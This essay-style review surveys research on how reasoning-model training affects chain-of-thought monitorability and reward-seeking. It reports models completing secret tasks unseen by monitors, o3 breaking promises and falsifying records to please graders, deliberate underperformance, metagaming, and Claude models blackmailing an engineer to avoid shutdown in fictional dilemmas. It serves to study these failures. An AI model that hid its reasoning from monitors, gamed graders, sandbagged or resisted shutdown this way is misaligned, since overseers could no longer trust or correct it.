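Anthropic's evidence on Mythos Preview is less reassuring. In April, the company did not know whether the exposure had significantly affected the model's reasoning, but considered it plausible that the model had become better at keeping things out of its reasoning. One of the company's tests, SHADE-Arena, gives a model an ordinary task and a secret one, and measures how often it completes the secret task without a monitor noticing. Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time when it wrote long chains of thought, compared with about 0% for earlier models.

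According to Mowshowitz's summary, by August Anthropic believed that the exposure had substantially damaged Mythos Preview's monitorability and that the SHADE-Arena results reflected this damage. Anthropic saw no evidence that the model's reasoning had become less faithful in other ways.

The April results alone would not justify such a firm conclusion. Mythos Preview was much more capable than Opus 4.6, which might make it better at secret tasks even without the exposure. Two other tests showed no clear increase in secrecy. On a private test closer to Anthropic's own use of its models, Mythos Preview did slightly better or slightly worse than Claude Opus, depending on the setup. When Anthropic told models to protect a password during long conversations, none did so reliably, and Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.6. Anthropic would need to compare Mythos Preview with a copy trained without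 the error to separate the effect of the exposure from that of greater ability.

Redwood Research noted in the spring that Anthropic's case for the safety of Mythos Preview did not rely much on monitoring the model's reasoning. But one of the August report's main claims, that current models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, is based partly on evidence that they are bad at leaving things out of their chain of thought. Mowshowitz points out that many of the report's other claims would fail if that claim were wrong.

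### Rewards for answers can change the reasoning too

Even if a company hid all reasoning from its graders, training would still influence that reasoning. The same network produces the reasoning and the answer, so a habit that training rewards in one can appear in the other. If graders prefer answers that sound careful and well-meaning, the model may begin to reason in that style too, even when it isn't being careful. Redwood Research reports that researchers have observed this spillover, and thinks it could plausibly do more damage than OpenAI's small amount of accidental grading.

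Spillover should be stronger in a model that does not clearly separate its chain of thought from its answer. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suspects that Anthropic's models lack a clear separation, since they sometimes reason in the answer. He guesses that they put noticeably less of their reasoning into the chain of thought than OpenAI's models do, and that the accidental exposures are not the main reason for this difference.

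Habits can also pass from one model to the next, because both companies sometimes train new models to imitate text from older ones. Anthropic did this early in Mythos Preview's training. Those older models had learned from still older ones, going back to some that had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Correcting the reward code does not undo this. If a model whose reasoning was exposed to graders learned to leave something out, its successors may learn the same omission from its transcripts, even if no grader ever had access to their reasoning.

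Redwood Research thinks campaigners and company staff should not focus too heavily on keeping graders from seeing a model's reasoning. Doing so is worthwhile but may not be enough to keep the chain of thought informative. A developer would also need to measure how well the chain of thought can be monitored after changing how answers are trained or which transcripts a new model imitates.

### How much control models have over their reasoning

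A model could also leave something out of its reasoning on purpose. With GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI began publishing a measure called CoT controllability, which tests whether a model can deliberately control its chain of thought. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that reasoning models almost always fail this test in an accompanying OpenAI study. OpenAI considers the low scores a good sign, because a model that cannot control its reasoning would have trouble hiding a plan from a monitor.

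Low controllability is less reassuring when graders have read the reasoning by accident. Reinforcement learning can make a kind of remark rarer without the model deciding to avoid it, just as the hospital cart changed its route without any information about the sensor's purpose. A model could therefore fail every request to control its reasoning and still have stopped making remarks that graders once penalized.

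The early results also may not hold for later models. In its November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI reports that the model was better than its predecessor at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests.

Changes to a model's architecture could make its reasoning text less revealing, regardless of what graders are shown. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a 2026 blog post, cites a report by the news site The Information that OpenAI was using a technique called recurrent depth, which can make a model's reasoning less faithful and harder to monitor. According to the report, this had not been a problem in practice with Astra, the model OpenAI was then about to release.

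## What models learn from a penalty: the reason for it or the grader's preferences

A model that scores well on safety may have learned what is harmful or what its grader penalizes. Suppose the grader subtracts points when the office assistant invents figures in an expense report. One version of the assistant leaves a missing figure blank because a false one could mislead whoever sets the budget, while another does so because it expects the grader to check. As long as the grader catches every invented figure, both versions write the same reports and earn the same scores.

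The two versions behave differently only where the grader is wrong. If the grader cannot check taxi fares, the version that learned about harm still leaves them blank, and the version that learned the grader's preferences makes them up. Training on such cases favors the second version. Suppose a blank earns 6 points, an undetected invention earns 8, and the grader misses inventions in 2 tasks out of 100. The first version then averages 6 points and the second 6.04. Fixing the grader removes this advantage but doesn't reverse it. An accurate grader scores both versions equally, so reward alone cannot select the one that learned about harm.

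*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by OpenAI and the AI safety company Apollo Research, calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Reward-seeking differs from cheating. The team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), points out that a model may skip difficult tests out of a narrow habit that involves no idea of a grader, and that a reward-seeking model may behave very well while it expects good behavior to be rewarded.

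### Giving a model false beliefs about its grader

One way to test this is to tell a model what its grader prefers and see whether it complies, but capable models often recognize the setup. In one trial, GPT-5.5 treated the stated preference as a test and followed the users' preference instead. Another model also followed the users' preference, reasoning that graders would reward this.

Højmark and colleagues retrained the models on invented memos, news articles and academic papers, written as if the grader had a particular preference. They used about 4,600 documents for each preference. The documents described what the grader rewards but never how a model responds, so that the model could not simply copy a described response.

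One such belief is not enough. If a model starts writing Python lists in a certain style after learning that the grader likes it, it may have concluded that users like it too. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model. In one, the grader prefers a feature $f$ and another authority, such as the users, prefers the opposite. In the other, the preferences are reversed. The measure is how much more often $f$ appears in the first copy's work:

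$$\text{grader gap}=\text{rate}_f(\text{grader for, users against})-\text{rate}_f(\text{grader against, users for}).$$

A model that follows the grader has a positive gap, one that follows the users has a negative gap, and one that ignores both has a gap of zero. The researchers used log-odds instead of percentages in most comparisons, because a habit that already appears in 95% of programs can rise by at most 5 percentage points.

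### o3 at different stages of training

They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a single reinforcement learning run meant to improve the model's abilities. None had gone through safety training.

The first experiments used three choices of programming style with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. They compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Testing every pairing required 36 retrained copies of each model version. On average over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favor over each of the other three grew between the earliest and latest versions, while the gaps among those three changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on short Python problems but small or uncertain on some of the other tests.

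Because the choice of quotation marks is harmless, the researchers repeated the experiment with honesty. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its programming task. The table shows how often the model broke this promise. Each figure is based on about 300 attempts.

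| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. An ordinary safety test could therefore have rated it an improvement, if the model believed that the test rewarded honesty. In a second test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory records, the gap was again small in the early version and large in the late one.

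Before reading any documents, the late version already broke its promise about as often as in the 87% condition, so nearly all of its change came from the documents in which the grader rewards honesty. In the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made the early version more honest, whichever behavior the grader rewarded.

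### How far to trust the measurement

To check the method, the researchers trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified whom each copy had been trained to please. On three other tests, the copy trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader, which the researchers attribute to weak training of that copy.

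They also used two models that Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks until they cheated by editing the tests. For one style choice, this training raised the average grader gap from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had learned something broader than how to cheat that way.

The evidence about o3 comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Later versions might have absorbed the documents better, which would strengthen any preference they already had for the grader. The flat gaps between users and leadership don't rule this out, because a model indifferent between the two would show no gap however well it had absorbed the documents. Højmark and colleagues examined this explanation and several others and found none that accounted for the increase. They did not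 apply the method to the version of o3 that OpenAI released, which had gone through safety training.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks that software can check. The effect did not appear. This null result is hard to interpret, because Højmark and colleagues had to revise the documents and training extensively before the method worked, and a new model may need different ones. I would still take the result as a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking.

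### Models that reason about their scores

OpenAI reported in March 2026 that, over the same o3 run, the model's chain of thought also increasingly speculated about how it would be scored or who might be watching, which the company calls metagaming. On tests of alignment (whether a model's behavior matches its developers' intentions), the share of samples in which the model remarked that the task looked like such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the run contained no alignment tasks. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the trend, because metagaming also rose on a test where reasoning length stayed about the same.

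Some of this reasoning led directly to bad answers. In an example that Højmark and colleagues selected, a user asked for a random odd number, and stray data in the prompt showed a grader that rewarded even ones. A late version of o3 answered 4. But a model can reason about its grader and then ignore the grader's preferences, so the frequency of such reasoning doesn't measure reward-seeking.

Later safety training had mixed effects. On an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only slightly, from 62.1% to 58.3%, between the end of this run and the released model. On a test where high scores would block the model's release, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. On the test with regulatory records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%.

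The last result may not be a success, because OpenAI could not tell whether the model had learned to act well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. Højmark and colleagues cite evidence from Anthropic that a model can have such thoughts without writing them down. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's activations found signs of grader awareness, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

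Metagaming is rare in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with its coding agent and 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT responses.

### Training on the test and training on advice

Safety training might do better if it taught the reasons for a rule along with the rule. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic investigated this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), after Claude 4 models had behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI agent learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. The models sometimes blackmailed the engineer.

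The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant never takes the harmful option. This had surprisingly little effect. They then generated the assistant's responses with extra instructions about ethics and openness, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant still declined the harmful option in these responses, but usually explained why. In a third dataset, the user faced the dilemma instead of the AI. The user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight, and asked the assistant for advice.

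The last column averages three tests, in which the model can blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Added training data | Tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, harmful option declined | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, declined with ethical reasoning | 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | About 1% |
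| Advice to users | 3 million | 1% or less |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on the largest set of dilemmas, with about one twenty-eighth as much data. The model trained on advice also did best in a separate automated audit by Kutasov and colleagues, which covers a wider range of misbehavior. Training on dilemmas like those in the test had not reduced misbehavior on such audits, so if a developer had trained on them, the test would no longer have been a useful warning sign and the model would have been little safer.

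Anthropic's released models fit this account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas like those in the test and almost never resorted to blackmail. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas. The two models also differ in other ways, so the experiments with Sonnet 4 are better evidence.

The researchers also trained a model on stories about AIs that behave well and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though few if any of the stories involved anything like blackmail. In smaller models, the benefit of the constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning on tasks meant to discourage harm.

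### Whether this teaches a model of harm

The drop from 15% to 3% is the clearest evidence that reasons matter, because the assistant declined the harmful option in both datasets. The advice data also support this. Claude drafted each piece of advice, then rewrote it to fit the constitution more closely. Without the rewriting, the rate of harmful actions was 19%, barely better than with no added training.

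The model learns more from these data than a list of forbidden acts, but it doesn't learn to estimate risk. In a sample of its reasoning after the advice training, it considers blackmailing the engineer, notes that this would violate someone's privacy and manipulate them through threats, and concludes that the company has a right to shut it down. It considers who would suffer, but not how likely each harm is or how bad it would be. OpenAI's safe completions come closer to estimating risk because they are scored on how much an answer would help someone cause harm.

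The results also don't show that the model cares about the reasons it gives. The constitution describes what Anthropic wants, so a model trained on it might just have learned its developer's preferences in more detail. Højmark and colleagues used the same technique, training on invented documents, to change what a model believes an authority prefers. Researchers could use it to give copies of the constitution-trained model opposite beliefs about what its grader rewards, then repeat the blackmail test. If the blackmail rate hardly changed, the model would have learned more than what scores well.

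Two observations by Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the models learned the lesson incompletely. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a sabotage test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. After training on the constitution, models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they think, and this difference persisted in Opus 4.5. The researchers also don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating.

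Other attempts to make good behavior carry over have had some success. At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness in realistic situations from health, science and education, and behavior improved on several alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on the open model GPT-OSS-20B but got much weaker results on other models. They suspect their training data weren't good enough for those models and newer models had less room to improve.

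Training aimed at a test can also improve behavior outside that test. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods that improved scores on several safety benchmarks at once. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used and in longer simulated conversations. Optimizing several benchmarks together may have helped, since a method gains little from a trick that works on only one of them.

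Kutasov and colleagues write that it is still unclear whether their methods will keep working as models become more capable, and that their audits cannot rule out situations in which Claude Opus 4.5 would take catastrophic action on its own.

### Why varied training might favor reward-seeking

More varied training is a natural remedy for narrow lessons. When Kutasov and colleagues added unused tools and more varied instructions to ordinary safety tasks, the model's behavior in the dilemmas improved faster. But variety may also help a model learn to please graders.

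Training can spread a trait that no reward mentions, as long as answers with the trait tend to score well. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks this with the Price equation, which biologists use to follow traits in a population. Let $z$ be how strongly an answer shows a trait, and $w$ the factor by which an update multiplies that answer's probability. The average level of the trait then changes by

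$$\Delta\bar z=\operatorname{Cov}(w,z).$$

If 10% of answers cater to the grader and an update makes those answers 20% more likely, their share rises to 12%. If no answers cater to the grader, the covariance between that trait and reward is zero, and training cannot spread it. In a small artificial experiment, traits that correlated positively with reward became more common and those that correlated negatively became rarer, although the reward did not depend on any of them.

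Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. These measurements could help test the hypothesis in *Physics of RL* that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely.

An invented example shows how this could happen. A model can solve each kind of task either with a habit specific to that kind or by working out what the grader wants. At first it is 10,000 times as likely to use the habit. Both strategies succeed, and each training episode makes a successful strategy 1% more common. Each habit gains only from episodes of its own kind of task, while working out what the grader wants gains from every episode. After 1,200 episodes, divided equally among the kinds of task, the relative likelihood of the two strategies is as follows.

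| Kinds of task | Attention to the grader, relative to the specific habit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 times as common |
| 2 | 0.04 times |
| 10 | 4.6 times |
| 100 | 14 times |

The example assumes that whatever the model learns about pleasing graders in one task carries over fully to the others. *Physics of RL* describes a toy model in which reward-seeking can come to dominate, even if it starts out very rare, when training is varied enough.

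Avoiding harm is a general strategy, as is guessing what the grader checks, so varied safety tasks could favor either one equally. But avoiding harm earns no extra reward on a mathematics problem, where guessing what the grader checks may still help. If this is right, the danger comes mainly from varied training in abilities. The model's starting point also matters, since in *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* whatever is already common tends to grow fastest. That would be a reason to teach the constitution before reinforcement learning begins, as Kutasov and colleagues did.

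The o3 experiments don't test the hypothesis, because the later versions of o3 had simply trained for longer. Olmo's null result doesn't test it either. A direct test would be to train copies of one model with the same amount of computing, some on few kinds of task and others on many, and then measure the grader gap in each. A gap that stayed flat or shrank as variety increased would count against the hypothesis, provided the copies absorbed the documents about the grader equally well. A gap that grew only on tasks resembling those in training would also count against it, because the hypothesis relies on the strategy carrying over to new tasks.

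A small gap would not rule out related motives. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes models that might aim to be deployed, whatever reward they get. Such a model could ignore a grader's preference about quotation marks but behave well only when it thought its release depended on good behavior.
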